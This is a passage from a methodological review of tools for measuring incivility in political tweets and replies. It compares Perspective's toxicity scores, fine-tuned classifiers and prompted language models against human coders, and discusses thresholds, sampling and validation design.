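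Politicians or their staff wrote the tweets in this test, so the result bears most directly on research about politicians' own language. It is a serious problem for a study that labels individual congressional tweets uncivil, but less of one for Frimer and colleagues, who tracked an average over a decade. Their scores also agreed moderately with ordinary observers' ratings of such tweets. The two results can both be right, because an F1 depends on where coders draw the line between civil and uncivil. Motte, who studied all tweets by members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022, kept Perspective as the main measure but added a check by a language model with a definition specific to political incivility.

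Agreement is probably better on replies than on statements by members of Congress. Members of Congress can attack an opponent's honesty or motives without using rude words, whereas Perspective was trained mostly on comments by the public, many of them blunt. But a politely worded reply can also be uncivil, and the result for Congress doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Three news programmes, rated by people and by Perspective

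Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, ran a more detailed test on spoken news. They used transcripts of *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity* from the 17 days in February 2019 for which they had all three. One research assistant read all 51 transcripts and marked turns (one speaker's uninterrupted remarks) that seemed notably uncivil or notably civil. To give raters some context, another assistant cut passages of about 200 words around those turns, then added others at random. This produced 219 snippets, with 105 around uncivil turns, 66 around civil ones and 48 chosen at random.

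Two other people rated each snippet without knowing why it was in the set. They used four ten-point scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome and calm to agitated. The researchers averaged the four scales and then the two raters, giving each snippet a score from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil). The raters agreed well, with correlations within pairs ranging from 0.65 to 0.86 and only one of the six pairs below 0.75. Of the 105 snippets around turns that the first reader had marked as uncivil, only three averaged a little under 5.

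Perspective's scores for the snippets correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Every pair of human raters agreed more closely than that, so the claim that Perspective does as well as another human rater does not hold for this material. For whole transcripts, Hede and colleagues compared the number of turns the first reader had marked as uncivil with the number that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, and found a correlation of 0.29.

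| Programme | Human rating of snippets (1 to 10) | Perspective score of snippets (0 to 1) | Uncivil turns per transcript, human reader | Turns per transcript scored 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* (Fox News) | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

People and Perspective both rated *Hannity* the least civil programme. People rated PBS the most civil, but Perspective scored it as less civil than MSNBC. This reversal is slight on the snippets. Hede and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but the averages differ by only 0.02 and their confidence intervals overlap. The reversal is much clearer in the transcripts, where Perspective flagged almost five times as many turns on PBS as on MSNBC, while the human reader marked about four times as many on MSNBC as on PBS.

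Sarcasm explains part of the disagreement between the raters and Perspective. In one MSNBC passage, a speaker says of the president, "I know he doesn't read, but perhaps someone could read" him the Constitution. The raters scored it 7.75 out of 10, while Perspective scored it 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. In another, a speaker mocks the president for proposing Fourth of July fireworks and predicts that he will soon claim to have invented rap music. It scored 7.63 with the raters and 0.10 with Perspective. Both scores were high for a *Hannity* snippet that calls people "psychos" and "too stupid to listen", at 8.13 from the raters and 0.80 from Perspective.

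Perspective also gave high scores to harmless words. To find them, Hede and colleagues sampled 2,671 words from the programmes and put each into five sentences that would not be rude with any word in the gap, such as "We wrote WORD on the page" and "Did he say WORD?" They judged 65 of the words offensive. Sentences with these words averaged 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the rest, and about half of the offensive words stayed below 0.5 in every sentence, so Perspective was doing more than matching words against a list. But "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "feminism", "women" and "African-Americans", which the researchers judged inoffensive, each raised at least one of the five sentences to 0.5 or more, as did "killed", "rape" and the name "Dick". Jigsaw had already altered the model to stop identity words from having this effect.

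Another 325 inoffensive words, including "Trump", "Obama", "Republicans", "Democrats", "voters" and "you", never reached 0.5 but raised the score more than ordinary words did. Each adds little, but these words are very common in replies to politicians. Hede and colleagues found both sorts of words in far more segments on PBS than on MSNBC, which helps to explain the reversed ranking. PBS guests also used strong language about events. One, a teacher from a school where there had been a shooting, called the idea of arming teachers the stupidest thing she had ever heard, and few listeners would call her uncivil.

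Differences in concept explain less of the mismatch between toxicity scores and human judgements of incivility than the critics' argument requires. Mocking a president for not reading is disrespectful, and Perspective's own definition of toxicity includes disrespect, so a better classifier would catch it. A better classifier would also avoid giving high scores to sentences that merely mention Muslims or women. The rating scales do suggest a difference in concept, because they run from calm to agitated and from cooperative to quarrelsome. An angry but respectful speaker would score as uncivil on these scales but would not be uncivil under Coe, Kenski and Rains's definition, which allows heated disagreement.

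The design has other limits as evidence about replies. The snippets are speech from edited television and, at about 200 words, are much longer than most tweets. Almost half came from turns that a reader had singled out as uncivil, which widens the range of ratings and probably raises the correlation, so the figure for ordinary news may be lower than 0.51. The scores also predate the version of Perspective that Lees and colleagues described in 2022, and Jigsaw's later models may handle some of these words better. Hede and colleagues advised social scientists not to use Perspective at all to study incivility in political discourse, which goes well beyond their evidence from three news programmes.

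### How Perspective's labels came apart from its definition

Hartmann and colleagues make the broadest case against the tool. They draw on a social science tradition in which researchers move from a broad concept to a construct, meaning a specific and explicit definition, and then to an instrument that measures the construct, and must justify each step separately. In their view, Jigsaw justified neither step well enough, and the researchers who adopted the tool seldom supplied the missing justification.

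Hartmann and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a survey of 241 papers, 18 of which are critiques. Of the other 223, 83 use Perspective as a baseline in work on detecting toxicity or hate speech, 50 use it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. Hartmann and colleagues explain why the 83 baseline papers do not validate Perspective. If the human labels in a test describe something other than toxicity, such as hate speech, the result shows how closely Perspective tracks hate speech. If the labels describe toxicity, they usually follow Jigsaw's own rating scheme, so agreement shows only that the model learned the scheme. The check by Saveski and colleagues, whose workers applied Jigsaw's definition, has the same limit.

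Jigsaw's public definition and its rating scheme also differ. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while raters could apply the label if either condition held. Suppose that out of 100 comments 30 are rude, 15 are likely to drive people away, and 10 are both. The public definition makes 10 of them toxic, and the rating scheme makes 35 toxic. The pothole reply is rude but would hardly drive anyone away, so it is toxic only under the rating scheme. The voting reply might well drive away readers born abroad, so a rater could call it toxic for that reason alone. The rating scheme could therefore count polite intolerance as toxic, but a classifier can learn to do so only if raters noticed such remarks and marked them.

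Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxic comments drive people away. They cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and a finding by Saveski and colleagues that toxic conversations on Twitter grow larger, wider and deeper than others. An insult under a senator's post may put off some readers and attract others who want to join the fight, so a person who rates the comment in isolation has to guess which of those readers to consider.

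Perspective also scores one short text at a time, without information about who wrote a reply, whom it addresses or what post it answers, so identical words get identical scores wherever they appear. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this leaves out the relationships between people that make a remark toxic. Raters who saw comments without that information could not have taken it into account either.

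Their objection to the scale is that Jigsaw normalises it to an even split of toxic and harmless texts, which makes it risky to read an average score as a rate of incivility. But rescaling the scores does not affect how well they separate uncivil replies from civil ones, as long as the scores stay in the same order. A researcher with human labels from the right material can correct for the scale by choosing a new threshold or recalibrating the scores. These corrections cannot fix the missing context or the mismatch between label and definition, because those problems affect how the texts are ranked.

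Hartmann and colleagues are most critical of studies that use the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without acknowledging that it was designed for something else. They give Kim and colleagues and Frimer and colleagues as examples, and add that Gervais and colleagues document the same practice in research on political incivility. The criticism is too harsh on the two examples, because both studies chose a narrow concept and said so. Kim and colleagues also cited the earlier scholars whose focus on tone and word choice they followed. The criticism is still fair in one respect, because "incivility" in a title or headline suggests more to many readers than the narrow definition covers.

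### The defence that a proxy is good enough

Supporters of the score can accept that toxicity and incivility differ and still use one as a proxy for the other. Alvarez and Morrier (2023) make this case in *A Gladiatorial Arena*, which uses Jigsaw's Perspective to score 122,084 speeches from Question Period in Canada's House of Commons, when members question the government. Because Perspective was built for online comments, they each labelled the same 500 randomly chosen speeches as toxic or not, following a procedure close to the one that produced Perspective's training labels. The scores correlated with the two sets of labels at 0.44 and 0.41, which they called "convincing evidence" that the scores align with expert judgement.

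Alvarez and Morrier counted a speech as flagged if its score was above average, and they report precision and recall with Perspective as the standard and themselves as the classifiers. With their labels as the standard instead, Perspective's precision was 0.65 against one author's labels and 0.24 against the other's, and its recall was 0.71 and 0.83. That gives an F1 of about 0.68 for one author and 0.38 for the other. These figures imply that one author marked about three times as many speeches toxic as the other. An F1 of 0.33 may therefore reflect the coder as well as Perspective, because changing the coder can change the F1 almost as much as changing the tool.

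The speeches also scored very low on Perspective, with an average of 0.054 and a maximum of 0.72, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged almost none of them. Alvarez and Morrier instead compared average scores between parties and between weeks nearer to or further from an election. These comparisons work even if the score tracks incivility only loosely, provided it does so equally for everyone compared.

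Even Hede and colleagues' results support using toxicity scores to detect blatant abuse. Only one of the snippets that people rated civil or borderline scored above 0.5 on Perspective. At the uncivil end, the scores rose with the human ratings, mostly on *Hannity*, where the incivility took the form of name-calling much like that in online comments. A researcher counting the open insults a candidate receives is looking for roughly what Perspective was built to find.

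Hartmann and colleagues caution that their critique may not do justice to cases in which Perspective worked well. Outsiders could document its failures unusually well because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and evaluations of the tool's bias. No comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors, so the amount of criticism is a poor guide to whether another tool would do better. Hartmann and colleagues also cite work by Tonneau and others in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in realistic conditions but still outperformed the academic models.

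Toxicity scores are hardest to defend as a proxy for incivility when the people being compared are uncivil in different ways. Hede and colleagues' evidence suggests that a programme that insults people scores higher than one that mocks them, even if viewers find both disrespectful. The same could happen with replies. If one senator's critics swear and another's prefer sarcasm, the first senator will appear to receive more incivility, and averaging over a million replies will not remove the difference.

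Human labels can correct for this mismatch if the coders use the researcher's own definition of incivility. Rajadesingan and colleagues, working on Reddit, had people label a sample from each band of scores. This method also works with a score that measures a related concept, because the classifier only sorts the texts and people judge which ones are uncivil. The further the score is from the researcher's concept, the less the sorting helps and the more labels are needed. A researcher comparing two senators would need a labelled sample from the replies to each.

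Of the studies described so far, the one by Theocharis and colleagues gives the best evidence on replies themselves. Its crowd workers applied a definition of "uncivil" that was wider than toxicity, yet a model that used only Perspective's scores still predicted their labels with an AUC of 0.80. The scores therefore carry a good deal of information about incivility in a broad sense, at least as crowd workers apply it. How much they miss depends on how many uncivil replies are polite. In Papacharissi's newsgroups, more than half of the uncivil messages were polite, but she counted mild stereotypes as uncivil, and replies on a platform like X may well be ruder.

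## The view that the definition should be built into the classifier

Human labels can correct an estimate based on toxicity scores, but the scores still rank replies by how rude they sound. Some researchers therefore build their own definition of incivility into the classifier. They write the definition down, have people label texts by it, and then either train a model on those labels or include the definition in a large language model's instructions. They argue that coders and Perspective disagree partly because Perspective measures something different from what the coders are asked to judge, so a classifier based on the coders' definition should agree with them more often. The evidence for this is strong for intolerance and much weaker for rudeness.

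### Training a model on the researcher's labels

The usual method is fine-tuning. Researchers take a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, already trained on a large body of English text, and train it further on several thousand labelled posts to predict the labels.

Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, did this with 40,136 tweets about immigration from the US and the UK. Rossini is a co-author, and the labels follow her distinction between uncivil tone and intolerant content. Four labels cover incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two cover intolerance (discrimination and hostility). A tweet can carry several labels. Ten undergraduates trained on the guidelines until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.68 in two consecutive weeks. They then labelled tweets separately and discussed every disagreement until they all accepted the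 same labels. About 55% of the tweets received no label. The most common label was discrimination, on 26%.

The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on tweets it had not seen. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* (Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 of roughly 0.7 in every category. Bianchi and colleagues also ran two existing classifiers, trained to find hateful or offensive posts, on the same tweets. These detected discrimination fairly well but did poorly on hostility and all four kinds of incivility.

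On HateEval, a separate test set of tweets about immigrants and women, the model's macro-F1 fell to 0.63. HateEval's labellers used a different definition of hate, so some drop was likely. Surprisingly, a similar model trained on HateEval's own labels scored only 0.52. A large, carefully labelled data set can evidently make up for a mismatch in definitions.

The sampling method also helped the model. The researchers searched for keywords, including loaded ones such as "illegals", "build the wall" and "steal jobs", and used Perspective to add likely toxic tweets to about 60% of the sample. A model can classify many of these tweets correctly by learning which phrases go with which label, but it may do worse on replies to a senator about roads or taxes.

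Pendzel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They collected tweets by people who followed at least two highly partisan or unreliable accounts, and picked out the political ones with a separate classifier instead of a list of topic words. From these they took 4,000 at random, 2,000 from new or very active accounts and 2,000 with high Perspective scores. They added 5,200 that an early version of their classifier scored as likely to be intolerant, but kept those out of the test set. Three to five crowd workers labelled each tweet as impolite, intolerant, both or neither. "Intolerant" meant silencing a social or political group, denying its rights or casting it as an enemy of the country. Of the resulting 13,100 tweets, 42% were labelled impolite, intolerant or both.

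The researchers compared several classifiers on held-out tweets from this set. They trained RoBERTa on about 9,000 of the other tweets and gave GPT-4 a definition and three labelled examples for each category.

| | Impoliteness F1 (AUC) | Intolerance F1 (AUC) | Any incivility F1 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 0.56 (0.84) | 0.19 (0.67) | 0.48 (0.85) |
| GPT-4 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
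| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 (0.87) | 0.59 (0.86) | 0.74 (0.86) |

By AUC, which needs no threshold, Perspective ranked tweets for incivility of any kind about as well as RoBERTa, which had been trained on thousands of the researchers' own labels. Perspective's F1 scores were far lower throughout, but the researchers took its threshold of 0.5 from earlier work and did not adjust it to their tweets. A lower threshold, chosen on labelled tweets, would probably have closed much of the gap in F1.

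No such adjustment would make Perspective good at detecting intolerance. Only 20% of the tweets it flagged were intolerant, in a collection where about 18% were, so a flag was almost no evidence of intolerance. Perspective's F1 of 0.19 is lower than the 0.30 from flagging every tweet. Training a model on the researchers' labels made a real difference here, because the model learned a distinction that a single toxicity score can't express.

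### Why intolerance is harder to learn

Every classifier in the comparison did worse on intolerance than on impoliteness, mainly because of vocabulary. Pendzel and colleagues used Shapley analysis, which estimates how far each word pushes a prediction up or down, to find the words that mark each category. For impoliteness these were mostly words like "stupid", "damn" and "idiot", which are rude almost anywhere. For intolerance they were words like "republicans", "leftists" and "party", which appear just as naturally in harmless tweets, so a classifier has to work out what the writer is claiming about the group. The trained model missed "You Republicans don't even know how to keep the electricity on!", which the crowd workers had called intolerant.

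People also found intolerance harder to label than impoliteness. Agreement between randomly chosen workers, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.54 for intolerance and 0.63 for impoliteness. Some of the model's errors are therefore cases where the label itself is disputed. For example, the workers marked a demand to impeach Biden or charge his administration with treason as neither impolite nor intolerant. The model classified it as intolerant, and the researchers thought that was defensible. The model also had fewer intolerant tweets to learn from, about 2,300 compared with 3,600 impolite ones. Results improved as the researchers added training tweets, though more slowly after about 4,000.

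A trained model learns a definition only from its training examples. The courteous reply that proposed taking the vote from citizens born abroad fits Pendzel and colleagues' definition of intolerance exactly. Yet only 1.8% of the tweets in their data mention immigration, and the researchers say their classifier mainly detects hostility between the political camps, so it might well label that reply harmless.

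Training a classifier on one collection and testing it on another shows how well it generalizes. Pendzel and colleagues ran this test only for incivility as a whole. Their model, trained on the new data, scored an F1 of 0.66 on the tweets to Congress that Theocharis and colleagues had labelled, compared with 0.60 for a model trained on those labels. On two other collections it scored 0.66 and 0.73, while models trained on the local labels scored 0.75 and 0.79. Averaged over the three, recall rose by 29% and precision fell by 25%. The model was trained on a collection that was 42% uncivil, and it flagged too much as uncivil in collections where the share was between 10% and 26%.

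In the opposite direction, a model trained on the three older collections scored only 0.60 on the new tweets, compared with 0.74 for the model trained on them. The researchers put this down to intolerant tweets, which the older collections rarely contain. (The paper prints the same precision and recall for this test as for the model trained and tested on Theocharis's labels, so one of the two results may be a copying slip.)

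Pendzel and colleagues ran RoBERTa on 2.6 million political tweets by 230,000 American users, and it classified 17.6% as impolite and 13.3% as intolerant. On the test tweets, however, its precision for intolerance was only 0.50, which means it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the tweets that were not intolerant. That is more than the share of all tweets it flagged as intolerant in the large collection. The false alarm rate must have been lower there, but the test results aren't enough to work out how much lower, or how much of the 13.3% is real. Human labels for a few hundred tweets from the large collection would have answered the question. The researchers note that manual coding of political Facebook comments in another language had found a similar share, 10.8%.

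### Turning a codebook into a prompt

Fine-tuning requires thousands of labels, while an LLM labeler needs only the codebook, the written rules that human coders follow. The researcher turns these rules into a prompt that states the task, lists the criteria, gives instructions for doubtful cases and restricts the answer to a word or number that a program can read. The program then sends the prompt to the model with each post. Researchers usually set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at or near zero.

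In *Toll of Trolls*, Jarman applied this method to political replies in the broad sense: more than three million tweets that mentioned members of the lower houses of US state legislatures between 2015 and 2018. The model's prompt was identical to the human coders' instructions. A tweet counted as hostile if it did any of a dozen things, such as using swear words or sarcasm, strongly criticising the legislator, demanding a resignation or including more than one question mark. It also counted as hostile if the coder or the model could not confidently call it "not hostile".

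In August 2023 GPT-4 labelled about 41,000 of these tweets, and three expert coders labelled 388 of them as a check. Jarman reports a reliability of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.75 for hostility. The published counts, which cover 383 tweets, explain the two figures:

| | Coders: hostile | Coders: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: hostile | 59 | 31 |
| GPT-4: not hostile | 7 | 286 |

GPT-4 and the coders agreed on 345 tweets, or 90%, so the 0.89 looks like plain agreement rather than kappa, which is about 0.70. GPT-4 labelled as hostile almost all the tweets that the coders did, but it labelled 90 in total, compared with the coders' 66. Counting GPT-4's labels would have put hostility at 23% of the tweets instead of 17%.

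Jarman then used GPT-4's labels to fine-tune HateBERT, a BERT model with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, and ran it on the full collection. The reported F1 is 0.77. Measured against the coders' labels, the model caught 101 hostile tweets, missed 24 and raised 67 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.69. The higher figure may come from the 3,101 held-out tweets that only GPT-4 had labelled. If so, it mostly measures how well one model reproduces another's labels, as the headline accuracy in Theocharis and colleagues' study also seems to.

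For a later part of the study, Jarman gave the same instructions to a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, and had coders check 2,991 tweets. The F1 for hostility rose to 0.79. Other studies allow the same comparison between the number of texts that a model flagged and the number that people did:

| Study and model | Precision | Recall | Texts flagged for every 100 that coders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarman, GPT-4, hostility | 0.66 | 0.89 | 136 |
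| Jarman, GPT-4 Turbo, hostility | 0.76 | 0.83 | 109 |
| Pendzel and colleagues, GPT-4, impoliteness | 0.67 | 0.66 | 99 |
| Pendzel and colleagues, GPT-4, intolerance | 0.56 | 0.42 | 74 |

The same family of models overcounted hostility, got the amount of impoliteness about right and undercounted intolerance. An instruction to treat doubtful cases as hostile, like Jarman's, would raise the count, while intolerance expressed without rude words would tend to lower it. Researchers can't assume that an LLM labeler errs in one known direction, so they need human labels for the particular concept and prompt they use.

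Motte used a narrower definition and applied it to tweets by members of Congress, not replies to them. The prompt defines toxic language as disrespectful or aggressive and as breaking the norms of civil political debate. It excludes respectful criticism, however strong, and profanity that demeans nobody. Two research assistants labelled 300 tweets by the same rules and agreed with each other on 89%. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, agreed with one of them on 92% and with the other on 89%.

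Motte concludes that the model is on a par with a trained coder. That is fair on this test, although the figures don't correct for chance. DeepSeek-V3's macro-F1 for toxicity was 0.87 on the tweets where the two assistants had agreed, which were easier to label. This figure isn't directly comparable with Jarman's 0.75, because it averages the F1 for toxic tweets with the F1 for harmless ones, which are easy to get right. Calculated the same way, GPT-4's result on Jarman's 383 tweets is 0.85. The two studies therefore found about the same quality of labelling, one on politicians' own posts and the other on posts addressed to politicians.

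### When the prompt uses Perspective's own definition

An LLM labeler is less useful to a researcher whose concept already matches the toxicity score. González-Bustamante (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation*, tested this on 1,000 Spanish-language tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile. The study's title mentions incivility, but both the coders and the models used Perspective's definition of toxicity. Two coders labelled each tweet and reached a kappa of 0.94, far above what most studies of incivility report.

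The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of model. Perspective had the highest F1, 0.88, at a threshold of 0.55, while GPT-4o and the best open model, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, both scored 0.84. At the more usual threshold of 0.70, Perspective's F1 fell to 0.70, the lowest of the seventeen set-ups. It produced no false positives but missed almost half of the toxic tweets.

González-Bustamante drew equal numbers of tweets from five bands of Perspective's scores, which favoured Perspective in one way by spreading the tweets evenly along its scale. The sampling also made all the results look higher than they would on ordinary replies. The published figures imply that the coders called about 53% of the tweets toxic, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.70, the same as Perspective at its usual threshold. GPT-4o flagged about 72% of the tweets, catching 99% of the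 toxic ones but also raising many false alarms.

A recalibrated toxicity score can measure rudeness as well as a language model can, so researchers interested only in rudeness can choose between them on cost and convenience. But if their concept of incivility includes intolerance, or excludes strong but respectful criticism, they can specify that in a language model's prompt, whereas a toxicity score can't reflect it.

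Some researchers use both tools in sequence. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, collected 1.85 million comments on videos about Trump or Harris from the weeks after their 2024 debate. They kept only comments that scored in the top tenth on Perspective and came from people with at least three such comments, then asked GPT-4.1 whom each one attacked. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of targets two lists share divided by the number of distinct targets across both. It was 0.87 between two human coders on 100 comments, and 0.72 between people and GPT-4.1 on 626 comments. GPT-4.1 could identify targets, which Perspective can't do, but it couldn't recover politely worded attacks that Perspective would have scored too low to keep.

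The language models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. Their F1 scores show how well GPT-4 and its contemporaries could apply a codebook, but are a poor guide to the limits of the method. Better models should be better at identifying what a sentence implies, and intolerance has been hardest to detect when it is implied. But they can't fix a vague definition or settle cases on which the coders disagree.

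### When a model predicts a group's judgement better than people do

A researcher may want to know how the public would judge a reply without a codebook. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can predict this better than human annotators. They define the target as the share of a group, such as American women, who would call a text toxic. A toxicity score is meant to predict nearly the same share.

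No single person can observe that share. If a proportion *p* of the group would call a reply toxic, one member's yes-or-no answer is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of *p*, with an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging the answers of *k* members divides that error by *k*. A language model gives nearly the same answer each time, so its error consists mostly of bias, the consistent distance between its answer and the truth. The model does better than *k* members of the group when

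$$\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}<\frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group in question. For women's judgements, one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The models also predicted a group's responses better than individual people did. People tended to underestimate how many would be offended, and women guessing men's responses were especially inaccurate.

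Matching the average of a few human raters is a modest achievement, because that average is imprecise. If 60% of a group would call a reply toxic, the average of four ratings typically misses that figure by about 24 percentage points (a squared error of 0.06). A model this accurate is still useful, because many data sets have only three labels per text and a model's estimate costs much less. Averaging repeated ratings from the same model adds little, because they share the same bias. Combining models from different companies helped slightly, though often not enough to beat the best single model. A large enough group of human raters will be more accurate than any model with a fixed bias.

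The advantage shrank for narrower and less common groups. In a second data set, of conversations with chatbots, the error grew as the researchers added characteristics to the group's description, and it was generally larger for racial minorities. People were also better than most of the models at judging where men and non-binary people would differ over a comment. Amin and colleagues warn against extending the result to contested subjects such as political orientation without separate tests. The comments they studied were not political replies, in which a Republican and a Democrat may read the same sentence differently.

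Letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes made its estimates worse. The transcripts suggest that it shifted from estimating how people would react to deciding whether the comment met a rule. That shift may suit a researcher who needs a codebook applied, but it would be a mistake to treat the resulting labels as a measure of public opinion or to check them against ratings from people who never saw the rules.

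### What can replace Perspective

Researchers who use Perspective need to choose a replacement before it closes. The alternatives differ in who wrote the definition and in whether researchers can keep a fixed version for later checks.

Detoxify is the closest substitute, and researchers can store a copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data, so they inherit Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is an online service that scores text in categories the company chose for policing content, which include harassment, hate and violence but not incivility. Guard models are language models built to check text against a policy. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, come with a list of harms that users can replace. With others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the user supplies the policy.

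| Tool | Whose definition | Can the researcher fix the version? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's, through its raters' labels | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI's content categories | No, the company runs it and decides what stays available |
| Open guard model with a written policy | The researcher's, as the model interprets it | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| LLM labeler on a company's servers | The researcher's, as the model interprets it | Only for as long as the company offers that version |
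| LLM labeler with downloadable weights | The researcher's, as the model interprets it | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The researcher's, through the coders' labels | Yes, by keeping a copy |

For most research on political incivility, downloadable models that apply the researcher's own definition seem best in theory. A guard model is not obviously better than a general model, because its developers trained it mainly on safety policies, and a rule about contempt for an opponent's honesty may be unlike anything in that training. Researchers can settle the choice only by comparing the models' scores with human labels on replies from their own data.

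### Prompts, updates and patterned errors

Critics of LLM labelers object that the result depends on the wording of the prompt. Suppose someone writes to a legislator, "Your vote on the road bill was a serious mistake, and I will be campaigning against you in November." Under Jarman's instructions this is hostile, because it criticises strongly and calls for an electoral loss, but under Motte's it is not toxic, because it is respectful. Both prompts work as intended, but a reader who compares the two studies' rates of "hostile" and "toxic" tweets would be comparing definitions. Human coders using the same two codebooks would disagree in the same way. A prompt has the advantage that anyone can read it, whereas the definition Perspective applies is implicit in thousands of raters' decisions.

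Less deliberate differences are more worrying. When Amin and colleagues added a definition, a scale and examples to the same question, the model's estimates changed enough to reverse its bias. Motte gave one toxicity prompt to five models and got macro-F1 scores from 0.70 to 0.90. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on toxicity, but Motte used DeepSeek-V3 because it did slightly better on average over seven labelling tasks. A team that tried only one of the weaker models might have concluded that the method failed.

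A company can also change or withdraw a model, and then nobody can rerun the original labelling. González-Bustamante repeated some of the labelling at different temperatures and found the GPT models reliable overall, but concluded that only open models make the labels fully reproducible. An update in the middle of a long study could be mistaken for a change in public behaviour. Jarman's two-step method partly avoids these problems, because the researcher keeps the fine-tuned classifier even if GPT-4 is withdrawn.

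A classifier can also agree well with human coders overall but make more errors for some groups than for others. When Jarman split the checks by the gender of the legislator, the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for tweets to men as for tweets to women, for both GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models. Suppose men and women each receive 1,000 replies, of which 200 are hostile, and a classifier catches all of the hostile ones. If it also flags 10% of the civil replies to men and 5% of those to women, it will label 28% of replies to men and 24% of replies to women as hostile. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but the true rate is 20% for both groups. An LLM labeler that was more likely to flag replies containing the word "you" could create the same kind of false gap between politicians whom people address directly and those they only talk about.

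Jarman argues that the bias makes the study's main finding more secure, because women received about twice as much gendered hostility as men even though the errors worked against that result. That reasoning holds for gendered hostility, but not for the finding that men and women receive similar amounts of general hostility, because false alarms on tweets to men could hide a real excess towards women. A regression check found no evidence that the legislator's gender affected the disagreements between the fine-tuned models and the coders. But the hand-labelled tweets contained only 91 errors on hostility, too few to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

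## How validation studies are designed and how far human coders agree

In a validation study, people label a sample of texts and researchers compare the labels with a classifier's output. The researchers must choose a definition, a sample, a group of coders, a way to resolve disputes, a threshold and a statistic, and each choice can raise or lower the published result. Sample size also affects what a study can show. A larger set of hand-labelled tweets could have shown whether Jarman's classifiers treated women and men alike, without any change to the classifiers.

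### The codebook and the sample

Researchers first write a codebook that tells coders what to look for. If it repeats the classifier's definition, as it did for Saveski and colleagues' crowd workers, agreement between the coders and the classifier will usually be higher than if it defines incivility in the researcher's own terms. The lower figure is more useful for a study of incivility because it also reflects the difference between incivility and the related concept that the classifier measures.

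Codebooks also differ in how much they leave to the coder. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured toxicity in 25 Reddit communities that discuss artificial intelligence. It used Perspective's definition and added boundary rules, such as one stating that criticism of AI companies is not toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting. Rules like this make it easier for coders to agree, and they help an LLM labeler that receives them, as the one in this study did. Perspective can't take such rules as input, so if it tends to flag harsh but respectful criticism, a rule that excludes such criticism will lower its precision.

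The next choice is which texts to label. Take a classifier that catches 61% of uncivil replies and wrongly flags 5% of civil ones, the rates that Theocharis and colleagues reported for tweets to Congress. A random sample of replies gives a fair picture of how it performs on the whole collection, but the sample has to be large, because only the uncivil replies in it count towards recall. For a margin of error of five percentage points (at the usual 95% confidence level), the researcher needs about

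$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.61\times 0.39}{0.05^2}\approx 366$$

uncivil replies. If 18% of replies are uncivil, the coders have to label about 2,000 to find that many. If 3% are uncivil, they have to label about 12,000.

Few teams can afford 12,000 labels, so many stratify by sorting the replies by toxicity score and drawing extra ones from the top. This can greatly inflate recall. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 replies are uncivil. The classifier flags 668 replies, of which 183 are uncivil, and misses the other 117 uncivil replies among the 9,332 it does not flag. If coders label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged replies, they will find about 137 uncivil replies in the first group and about 6 in the second. Recall calculated directly from these labels would be 0.96 (137 of 143) instead of 0.61 (183 of 300).

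The researcher can correct for this by weighting each label by the number of replies it stands for, which is 1.3 for a flagged reply and 18.7 for an unflagged one. That brings the estimate back to about 0.61, but it now depends on the half-dozen uncivil replies that the coders found in the unflagged half. If they had found three, the estimate would be 0.77, and if they had found ten, it would be 0.50. This design estimates precision correctly because the flagged replies that the coders read are a fair sample of all the flagged replies. The precision estimate would be too high if the researcher had added uncivil replies from elsewhere, such as threads notorious for abuse.

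Keyword searches also distort the sample. Zhang and colleagues tested one before collecting their data and found that it would have kept fewer than a third of the posts they had sampled by hand from communities devoted to the conflict over AI. They took every post instead. If the keywords include insults, a classifier will also do better on the sample than on ordinary replies, because it already recognises those words. Zhang and colleagues did exclude posts with fewer than five words in the body. In a study of replies to politicians, that rule would remove many short insults, such as "Resign, you crook". These are probably among the easiest texts to classify, so removing them would lower the measured recall.

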